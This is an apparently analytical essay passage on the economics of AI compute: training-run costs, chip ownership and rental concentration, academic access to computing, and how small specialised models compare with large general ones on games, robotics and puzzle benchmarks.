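The estimated training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is closer to the slowest trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a rental cost of $400 million to $500 million, or $200 million to $250 million when halved to be roughly comparable with the method based on wear. The 2.4-fold trend predicts about $220 million for February 2025, and the 3.5-fold trend about $460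 million.

One can also start from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in its summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions for ordinary training, renting the chips for that run would have cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. The cost could be higher if much of the training was reinforcement learning.

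A final training run at the frontier very likely costs at least several hundred million dollars and may cost several billion, which is enough to exclude every university and nearly every company.

### The research behind the final run

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before it begins, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

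| Company | Period | R&D computing (dollars) | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion | 9.6% | 480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 million | 22.6% | 32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 million | 12.3% | 27 million |

Total research spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues used a smaller multiple, 1.2 to 4, but they counted only the experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning for one model. Denain and Wu's totals also include basic research and projects that led to no release. Experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

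In theory, a company behind the frontier can avoid paying for some of this research by copying what worked and skipping the failures, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

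Even so, the table shows roughly what second-tier developers spend. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, each spent between $140 million and $220 million on R&D computing in a year, while OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much. Second-tier developers can release competitive models without OpenAI's budget, but they still spend far more than a university group can afford.

Spending at the frontier has risen greatly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times the 433 million it spent in all of 2023. That quarter's spending also exceeded the 8.9 billion spent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the first-half bill went to R&D and less than a third to serving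 customers.

Part of the jump came from higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that computing under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent 5 billion dollars on short-term capacity in the quarter. It has also signed commitments worth about 895 billion dollars, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only a company that expects very large revenue can sign contracts like that, so buying early and in bulk gives the leaders a further cost advantage over companies that rent short-term.

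### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest 50 billion dollars in American infrastructure. It did not have the cash to cover the plan at the time, and its revenue was running at less than 9 billion dollars a year. Outside investors have since provided nearly 50 billion dollars of debt for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

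The largest part is 34.5 billion for Google-designed chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which earns money from sales of these chips, has promised to cover losses on 30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt. They demanded 8.5% on the remaining 4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. Google gives similar support to the data centres that will house the chips.

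Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the leading labs from growing in the near term. That is good evidence about companies with fast-growing revenue and suppliers that have a reason to guarantee their debts, but a newcomer with neither would find it much harder to borrow. Debt guarantees also tie a lab more closely to its suppliers, which adds to the links between layers that worried Korinek and Vipra.

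### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final. The estimate omits smuggled chips and those made by some smaller manufacturers.

Ownership looks less concentrated on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index than it does by the five-firm share. Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three companies divided the remaining 36% equally, the five would contribute about 1,160 points to the index. The many smaller owners would add some more, but the index would probably stay below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

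The share of computing capacity held by owners outside the big five fell from 37% to 29%, but the amount they held grew. Epoch AI measures capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed. By this measure, the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million. Even if owners outside the big five still had 37% at the end of 2024, their capacity more than doubled in 2025, from about 2.5 million to 5.8 million.

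The developers of frontier models form a different group from the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
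| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the compute in operation depends on how long companies take to install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The developers' share is 38% in the first case and 51% in the second, so Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half depends partly on installation time.

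Both findings can be true because the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. Nearly all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to other companies, mostly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meanwhile, a large part of the capacity the big five own never reaches a frontier lab. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves other companies as well as business users of Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Smaller language-model developers, companies that host open-weight models, and people working on video, biology or robotics use some of the rest.

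Concentrated ownership of chips is a problem for a small developer only if the owners refuse to rent them out, charge too much or serve larger customers first. So far, anyone can rent a few chips, but they have become more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to 15 billion dollars a year.

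A 30% increase in compute prices adds less than 100 dollars to the 320-dollar training run for a humanoid controller, but several hundred thousand dollars to the costs of a company that needs a million chip-hours.

Frontier labs' share could also grow, so the half of the world's capacity that they don't use may not stay available to others. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for perhaps 15–20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and it would require enormous further investment.

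### The price of training a smaller model

The formula used for Grok 4 works at any scale. Each range below runs from the estimate under Denain and Wu's most favourable assumptions for ordinary training (35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour) to the estimate under their least favourable (15% and $3).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours at 25% utilisation | Cost of one run (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
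| 10²¹ | 1,100 | 1,200–5,600 |
| 10²² | 11,000 | 12,000–56,000 |
| 10²³ | 110,000 | 120,000–560,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.1 million | 1.2–5.6 million |
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) | 6.5 million | 7–33 million |

These costs are higher than the hardware trend in *Meek Models* implies. That trend put 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 1,000 dollars, which is close to what the formula gives for chips that always run at full speed, but real training programs don't achieve that. After the price rises of 2026, the upper half of each range is probably more realistic for someone renting at short notice.

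No single price separates small developers from large ones. A university group with a $50,000 grant could afford one training run of about 10²² FLOP, and a small firm might afford ten times that. Neither could afford to train Kimi K2.5. Both would also have to pay for experiments. If total research spending, including the final run, were four to ten times the cost of that run, as it was at the three companies above, the university group could afford a final run of only about 1–2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

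Small decision models fall at or below the bottom of this table, at least in the simple environments of the previous section. The computing barrier that Carroll and colleagues worried about is very high for general models and close to zero for small models like theirs. If large models become the norm for sequential problems, people without enough compute won't be able to build the standard kind of system, but they will still be able to afford a small model.

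### The price of adapting or using one

Adapting an existing model costs much less than training one from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of data. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, therefore takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and costs between $6 and $27. A much larger project, with 70 billion parameters and ten billion tokens, costs between $5,000 and $24,000.

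At these prices, staff cost more than computing. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median cost of $330,000 a year for a researcher or engineer at a leading lab, including shares and overheads. One month of that person's time costs $27,500, more than the computing for the ambitious project. Someone must also collect the data, and the original model's developer must have released its weights.

Using a model has the lowest cost barrier. A thousand-word exchange costs about a tenth of a cent at $1 per million tokens, a typical price for a cheap model. At the high end, turning a published security fix into a working attack cost roughly $1,000 in the Firefox example from October 2026. Someone who wants to run a large open-weight model privately can rent a server with eight H100 chips for $12 to $24 an hour. Running it all year costs $105,000 to $210,000, which only makes sense for an organisation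 that uses it heavily.

In 2026, customers paid less for the same use of AI models, while developers without long contracts paid more for chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. These lower prices may not last, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

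### Did computing costs push universities out?

Before Carroll and colleagues wrote about de-democratisation, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) had examined how unequal computing power affects AI research. It used 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on other subjects such as software engineering, to study how the rise of deep learning had changed who published.

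In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and deep learning suddenly became popular. Few people had expected this, so organisations could not have changed their research in advance. This let Ahmed and Wahed compare the number of papers each group published at AI conferences after 2012 with an estimate of how many it would have published without deep learning. They made the estimate by combining trends at conferences on other subjects, a method called *generalised synthetic control*.

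| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The increase for firms is large relative to their average of 23 papers a year per computer science conference. They published more on their own and worked more with elite universities.

This is fairly good evidence that the rise of deep learning caused the shift, provided that the other conferences are a fair comparison. It is weaker evidence that computing power was the reason, because deep learning also made private data more valuable and researchers more expensive. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. Their argument about computing power relies on a text analysis of the papers, which found that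 large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. We can't infer from this what the lower-ranked universities would have published with more chips.

A lack of computing power also doesn't easily explain why elite universities gained. Ahmed and Wahed write that elite and mid-tier universities both lacked computing power and large datasets, yet elite universities gained 40 papers while mid-tier ones lost 14. They suggest that elite universities got access by working with firms, offering trained scientists in return. If so, a university's ability to get past the computing barrier depended on its reputation and contacts.

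*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry teams working alone produced 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone.

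In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning event, teams with industry members reported equipment five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

Besiroglu and colleagues write that the compute divide "coincided" with fewer academic teams in compute-intensive research, not that it caused the decline. In the 25 largest subfields, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic teams alone. Universities may have left compute-intensive subfields because they couldn't afford them, but they also lack engineers who can run large clusters, and many academics prefer questions that need less computing. The measure for large models selects them by compute, so the academic share can fall because industry's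 spending grew faster, even if universities were training larger models than before.

Together, the studies make it likely that computing costs pushed academics away from building the largest models, but they don't show that these costs drove academics out of AI research. Many switched to adapting models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

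Newer evidence suggests that cheap hardware is still useful. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention particular chips. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled in a year to 9,823. The RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card, had 6,557 mentions, up 9%, and the index describes it as still useful in the "academic long tail". These counts cover companies as well as universities, and a paper that used one card counts as much as one that used thousands. They are consistent with both a growing gap in total computing power and plenty of research that a small group can afford.

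### What public computing could change

Ahmed and Wahed saw their results as a reason for governments to provide a "national research cloud". Besiroglu and colleagues name two such projects, the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in the United Kingdom. They want public programmes to favour work that companies neglect, such as safety research, independent testing of large models, and models for neglected diseases or less widely spoken languages.

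Public supercomputers have already helped academics train large models. An academic-led team used machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. It was the largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team at the time of the study, but it used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model.

Suppose a government rents 17,000 H100 chips, about 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At current prices of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip per hour, this costs between 220 and 450 million dollars a year. If 1,000 research groups share the chips equally, each has 17 of them all year, enough for about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. One group could repeat the training run for the humanoid controller in about five hours, but it would need more than 40 years to train Kimi K2.5.

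If the groups pool their chips instead, they can train a model of that size in 16 days, but training Grok 4 would take them almost four years. The same budget can therefore let a thousand groups do small-model research or pay for a few large public models, but neither use would bring universities to the frontier.

Such a programme could also help settle the question of cause. If it has more good applicants than it can serve, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare what the winners and losers published. A difference between the two groups would be much better evidence of the effect of computing power than trends over time.

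## How small specialised models compare with large general ones

A small model may cost only a few hundred dollars to train, but it reduces dependence on large developers only if people use it. They have reason to when it does the job better than a large general model, or nearly as well for much less money. Small specialised models have often met one of these conditions in games and in environments with plenty of data. General models have done better at controlling robots that must learn new tasks from little data.

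### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison should test the small specialised model and the large general one in the same environment with the same information, and count the full cost of training and running both. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

A common problem with these comparisons is that the models get unequal information. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compares a small reinforcement-learning program with three large language models on a number game. The small program uses a table of scores for each position and move rather than a neural network, and it practised for 30,000 games in an exact simulator. The language models received a text description of the position at each turn, along with the conversation so far. This is a reasonable way to find out how much practice helps, but it can't show which kind of model would learn more from the same practice.

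Scores also depend on the test program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two settings that had not been enabled. One lets the model keep its reasoning from turn to turn, and the other lets it condense a long history. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official test program.

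Size and specialisation are also separate properties, since specialised models can be large and general models can be small. A buyer can test a small specialised model against a large general one to decide which to choose, but the test cannot show whether a difference in performance came from size or specialisation.

### The first general agents

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network with 1.18 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of decision tasks. Gato could play Atari games, stack blocks with a robot arm and caption pictures. It learned the control tasks mostly by imitating specialist agents, which had to be trained first.

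On more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks, Gato got at least halfway from a random player's score to that of the specialist it had imitated. That range is impressive, but halfway is a low standard for anyone who needs only one of the tasks. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained on Atari alone did so on 44. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mixture, so the general model had less practice at these games and less capacity to spare for them.

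A specialist model with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, learned all 50 of the simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World and succeeded 96.6% of the time. Gato reached 90% of the expert's score on only three of the 45 Meta-World tasks in its training data. The two measures differ, so the gap is hard to quantify exactly, but someone who needed a model only for Meta-World would have had no reason to choose Gato.

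Broad training helped Gato learn a new task on a real robot. All its block-stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. But on the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers had left out of the training data, a network trained from scratch learned better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike that data.

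In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 200 million parameters on 4.1 billion recorded steps from 41 Atari games. Leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, it averaged 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the agents that had produced the recordings. It outscored them by aiming for a return that was high but plausible and choosing actions to match, much as UniMASK does with reward conditioning. Specialists trained on a single game still scored higher. Lee and colleagues had expected this, and wrote that they were not striving for the mastery or efficiency of game-specific agents.

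*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's AdA, an agent built to adapt to new tasks without further training. Its main version has 265 million parameters and operates in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules, for example that two objects vanish when they touch and a third appears. AdA experiments, remembers what happened and usually improves within minutes, about as quickly as practised human players. A conventional specialised model would need a new training run for each task.

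AdA is general across tasks and rules but has acted only in XLand. In that respect it resembles a large environment-specific model.

### When robots share their data

Robots are a harder test for specialised models because each laboratory has few recordings. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and trained two models on the part that covered nine robot arms. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters, while RT-2-X has 55 billion and started from a model trained on images and text from the web. The team ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

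Pooling data helped laboratories with small datasets. RT-1-X, which was trained on pooled data, beat the laboratory's own method on four of five such datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. It also beat RT-1, an identical 35-million-parameter network trained only on the local data, by a similar margin, so size can't explain its advantage over RT-1.

The results differed where the local dataset was already large. The next table includes Bridge, a large dataset for a robot arm called WidowX, which two universities tested separately.

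| Model | Parameters | Training data | Bridge, Stanford | Bridge, Berkeley | Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | that robot's dataset | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X | 35 million | nine robots | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | nine robots and the web | 50% | 30% | 91% |

Training on other robots' data made the small network worse in all three places, probably because it lacked the capacity to learn so many kinds of movement. The large network made up the loss. O'Neill and colleagues write that it outperformed RT-1, but in their figures it won in one place, tied in another and lost by one point in the third. With enough data of its own, the specialist RT-1 therefore did at least as well in two of the three places as a model almost 1,600 times its size.

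The large model's advantage appeared on tasks missing from the robot's own training data. The researchers tested the Google robot on skills that only the WidowX arm had demonstrated. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model of the same size trained only on the Google robot's data. When they removed Bridge, the WidowX dataset, from the pooled data, the rate fell to 42.8%, which suggests that much of the skill came from the other arm. Web training also contributed, since a five-billion-parameter version succeeded 48.7% of the time when it started from web training and 0% when it didn't.

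Pooling too many tasks can also hurt performance. *RoboAgent* (2023) compared three policies on heating soup, a kitchen activity made up of four tasks. Policies trained for a single task succeeded about 80% of the time on most of the tasks but only about 20% on the hardest, sliding in a bowl. A policy trained on all four tasks did better on most of them. A universal policy that also learned every other activity usually did worse than the four-task policy. This suggests that a robot learns more from related tasks in one setting than from a single task or a large mixture, at least with a network of modest capacity, which is encouraging for environment-specific models.

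General models have since cut the amount of data a new task needs. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), which is as large as Gato, learned 253 tasks and needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task. It could then practise the task and record its attempts as training data for its successor. A specialist model can practise too, but its attempts are only worth recording once it is fairly competent.

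The most careful of these comparisons is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. Its trials were randomised and blind, so the people running the robot did not know which policy was in control. They therefore could not favour the policy they expected to win by setting out the objects more helpfully for it or judging its doubtful attempts more kindly. Pretraining on many tasks made the policies more successful and more robust, and let the robot learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed.

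That result is strong evidence against training a separate policy for every task, but weaker evidence against small environment-specific models, because the baseline was a single-task policy. A policy trained on many tasks in one kitchen, the kind that did best in *RoboAgent*, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Language models against trained players

People now often ask language models to choose actions directly, without training them in the environment. Card and board games are convenient for comparing these models with specialised ones, because researchers can run many games and the results are clear.

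*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained five specialists with different algorithms to play a card game with chance and hidden cards. It copied them into one combined network, then improved that network by playing its versions against one another. Two open-weight language models also played, with the same information in plain text and the same list of allowed moves. Across 1.33 million games among all the players, the self-trained agents beat the language models. The equal information makes this a fair test of play, but the agents were better prepared because only they had practised the game.

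The same experiments show that an agent's ranking can depend heavily on its opponents. One setting controlled how often an agent practised against fixed outsiders instead of copies of itself. Changing it made an agent the best at beating a random player, a simple rule-based program and the two language models, but one of the weakest against other trained agents. The agent that won the most games in total was also not the one that beat the most opponents. A company that wants large wins over weak opponents and a company that must never lose a match might reasonably buy different agents.

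Both of those language models were open-weight, but *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested frontier models on three simple games. They played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. In Connect Four, each model played ten games against Monte Carlo tree search, a standard program that simulates many possible continuations before each move. No model won a game, and all lost quickly.

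Ten games is a small sample, and a model that wins none of them could still have a true win rate as high as 28%. The test also dates from August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. But the opponent was an old, simple search method that needs no training, only the rules and a little computing. Yang and colleagues point out that search can be highly effective when the rules are known and simulation takes little computing. A language model allowed to write and run code could program such a search itself, so the result applies only to models that pick each move unaided.

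Games with unknown rules favour general models much more. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize's standard test program carries forward only the notes a model selects. With an adapter from the provider, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with such an adapter.

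Purpose-built systems did fairly well on the same kind of game. The winner of the 2026 contest, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can download and run offline. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's standard score and far below its score with the adapter, though the contest used a separate set of games. These entries are not environment-specific models, because they specialise in learning unfamiliar games, and training a model on one particular game would not help here.

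### Very small networks on puzzles

A small network recently produced striking results on puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and at most seven million parameters. It keeps the question, a draft answer and a scratchpad in memory. In each improvement step, the network goes through three cycles of updating the scratchpad six times and then revising the draft. With 16 improvement steps, it runs 336 times on one puzzle, and it needs few parameters because it reuses the same ones in every run.

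A model with five million parameters, trained on 1,000 very difficult Sudoku puzzles, solved 87% of 423,000 new ones. The previous small model, with 27 million parameters, solved 55%. A version of the newer model with twice as many layers and fewer repetitions solved 79.5%, so a bigger network did worse with so few training examples. The largest improvement came from training the network through a whole cycle of updates instead of only the last two, without which the score was 56.5%.

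The model also solved 85% of a set of hard mazes. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few examples, and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the paper on the small model won first place among the contest's papers.

According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), the tiny network's results depended partly on heavy use of altered copies of the training puzzles, correction at many intermediate steps, and the combination of many answers at test time. These techniques are legitimate, but a fair count of the resources used has to include them. A puzzle is also an easier setting than a sequential decision problem, because it does not change while the solver works on it.

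The lead over general models did not last. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed much higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 at very different prices. To compare such systems, one can calculate what a solved puzzle costs in total:

$$K = \frac{T/N + c + (1-p)\,d}{p}$$

$T$ is the cost of training, $N$ is the total number of puzzles the system will attempt, $c$ is the price of one attempt, $p$ is the chance of success, and $d$ is the damage from a wrong answer. The table leaves out $T$ because training costs for these systems are not public.

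| System | Solved | Price per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle: wrong answers harmless | Wrong answer costs $10 | Wrong answer costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | **$0.83** | $33 | $318 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 | **$22** | $172 |
| Refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 | $56 | $64 | **$141** |

The contest entry is the best value if mistakes do no harm, for instance because someone can check an answer at a glance. If each mistake costs more than about $3.30, Claude is cheaper overall, and above about $62, the system with the highest price is the cheapest overall. A warehouse that loses a few seconds when its robot drops a box may therefore choose a small model that a hospital would reject.

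Faisal reports that a year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 contest, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. Four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit for contest systems as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Purpose-built systems that run on very little computing can therefore still score highly. But the Tiny Recursive Model's 8% is now far behind, so a small developer relying on it would have needed to replace it within months.

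### What a foundation model for reinforcement learning would need

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from whatever records their developers could collect. In *Position*, a short workshop paper from June 2026, Zighem and Vie argue that this practice explains why reinforcement learning still has no true foundation model. Researchers choose a family of environments by hand, such as Atari games or robot benchmarks, and get a model that suits that family. They lack a *prior*, a probability distribution over environments from which to draw the training examples. A good prior must take little compute to sample, cover the environments in which people will use the model, and have enough structure to teach the model something useful.

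Zighem and Vie take inspiration from TabPFN, a model that predicts missing entries in tables. Its developers trained it entirely on artificial tables, and it still works on real ones. Artificial Markov decision processes are just as easy to generate. A program picks the number of states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each state, and the rewards. It can then calculate the best policy exactly and use that as the correct answer in training.

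They also propose summarising the agent's history in a table. Existing models of this kind read the whole history, which grows with every step. In a small environment where the agent can see the full state, the order of past events adds nothing, so the table only needs to record, for each state and action, how often the agent has tried that action, the average reward, and how often each next state followed. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the table has $SA(S+2)$ numbers. The three-cell corridor from earlier needs 30, regardless of how many steps the robot has taken.

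Their prototype trained on random environments with two to a few dozen states. For each environment, the program simulated a limited amount of exploration, filled in the table and trained a network to predict the best policy from the table alone. Many environments could have produced the same table, so the network learns to average their best policies, weighted by how likely each environment is. If the table implies a 70% chance that the goal is to the right and a 30% chance that it is to the left, the network should go right with a probability of roughly 0.7.

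The researchers then tested it on small grids it had not trained on. In FrozenLake, the ground is slippery and some squares are holes. The table shows the median number of attempts each method needed to settle on a good policy. UCB-VI and Q-learning are standard methods that learn each environment from scratch.

| Environment | Pretrained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
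| 5 × 5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

These counts leave out the network's pretraining. The random environments used in pretraining included grid-shaped ones, so the tests resembled some of what the network had been trained on. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but it used problems that older methods already solve in seconds.

Larger problems are much harder. A grid of 100 by 100 cells with four actions would need a table of about 400 million numbers. Zighem and Vie expect difficulty even going from 50 states to 500, because the larger environments have a different structure. The method also fails if the agent can't observe the full state, as a robot in a warehouse usually can't. Zighem and Vie suggest describing states by their features, so that a model could evaluate an unfamiliar state by its similarity to familiar ones.

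Solving these problems could reduce concentration considerably. Developers could generate training environments instead of collecting them, which would remove much of the advantage that established companies get from their robot records and game logs. Companies with more computing power would still have an advantage, because a broader prior takes more training to cover. The hardest part may be specifying a distribution whose random environments resemble real ones. XLand comes closest among the systems described here, but its 10⁴⁰ tasks all take place in one kind of simulated world.

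### Specialists that needed enormous computing power

Some of the most famous specialised systems were far too expensive for a small developer to build. Each of the four systems in the next table either played one game or was trained separately for each game. DeepMind and OpenAI published the training figures. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| System | Game | Training | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
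| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 29 million games in 40 days | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Go | 5,000 TPUs generating games for 13 days | 1.6 million TPU-hours |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days | 406,000 TPU-hours |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |

AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in training. This estimate assumes 29 million games of around 200 moves each, with about 1,600 positions examined before each move and about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per position for a network of its size. Three years later, GPT-3, which could write about almost anything, used about the same amount, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

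These specialists took a lot of compute to train because they learned by trial and error in very complicated games. AlphaZero shows how much the compute depends on the environment. Its chess and Go versions could not play each other's game, but both were trained with the same method on 5,000 TPUs. The chess version trained for about nine hours, or 45,000 TPU-hours, and the Go version trained for 35 times as long.

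Such projects have become much cheaper. At the 2026 prices in the previous section, the computation for training OpenAI Five would cost between 80,000 and 370,000 dollars, and for AlphaGo Zero between 400,000 and 1.8 million dollars. These figures exclude failed experiments and, for OpenAI Five, the many ordinary processors that ran the game. A well-funded small firm could now consider a project like OpenAI Five, which only a few organisations could have attempted in 2019.

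### Conditions that favour each side

A specialised model is most attractive when its environment stays the same, is easy to simulate and has a clear measure of success, as in Go. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Cambridge, notes that reinforcement learning far exceeds human ability where developers can easily simulate new data, but that they can't do this for many of society's problems. A simulator built from existing records is only approximately right, and it can be badly wrong about situations the records don't cover.

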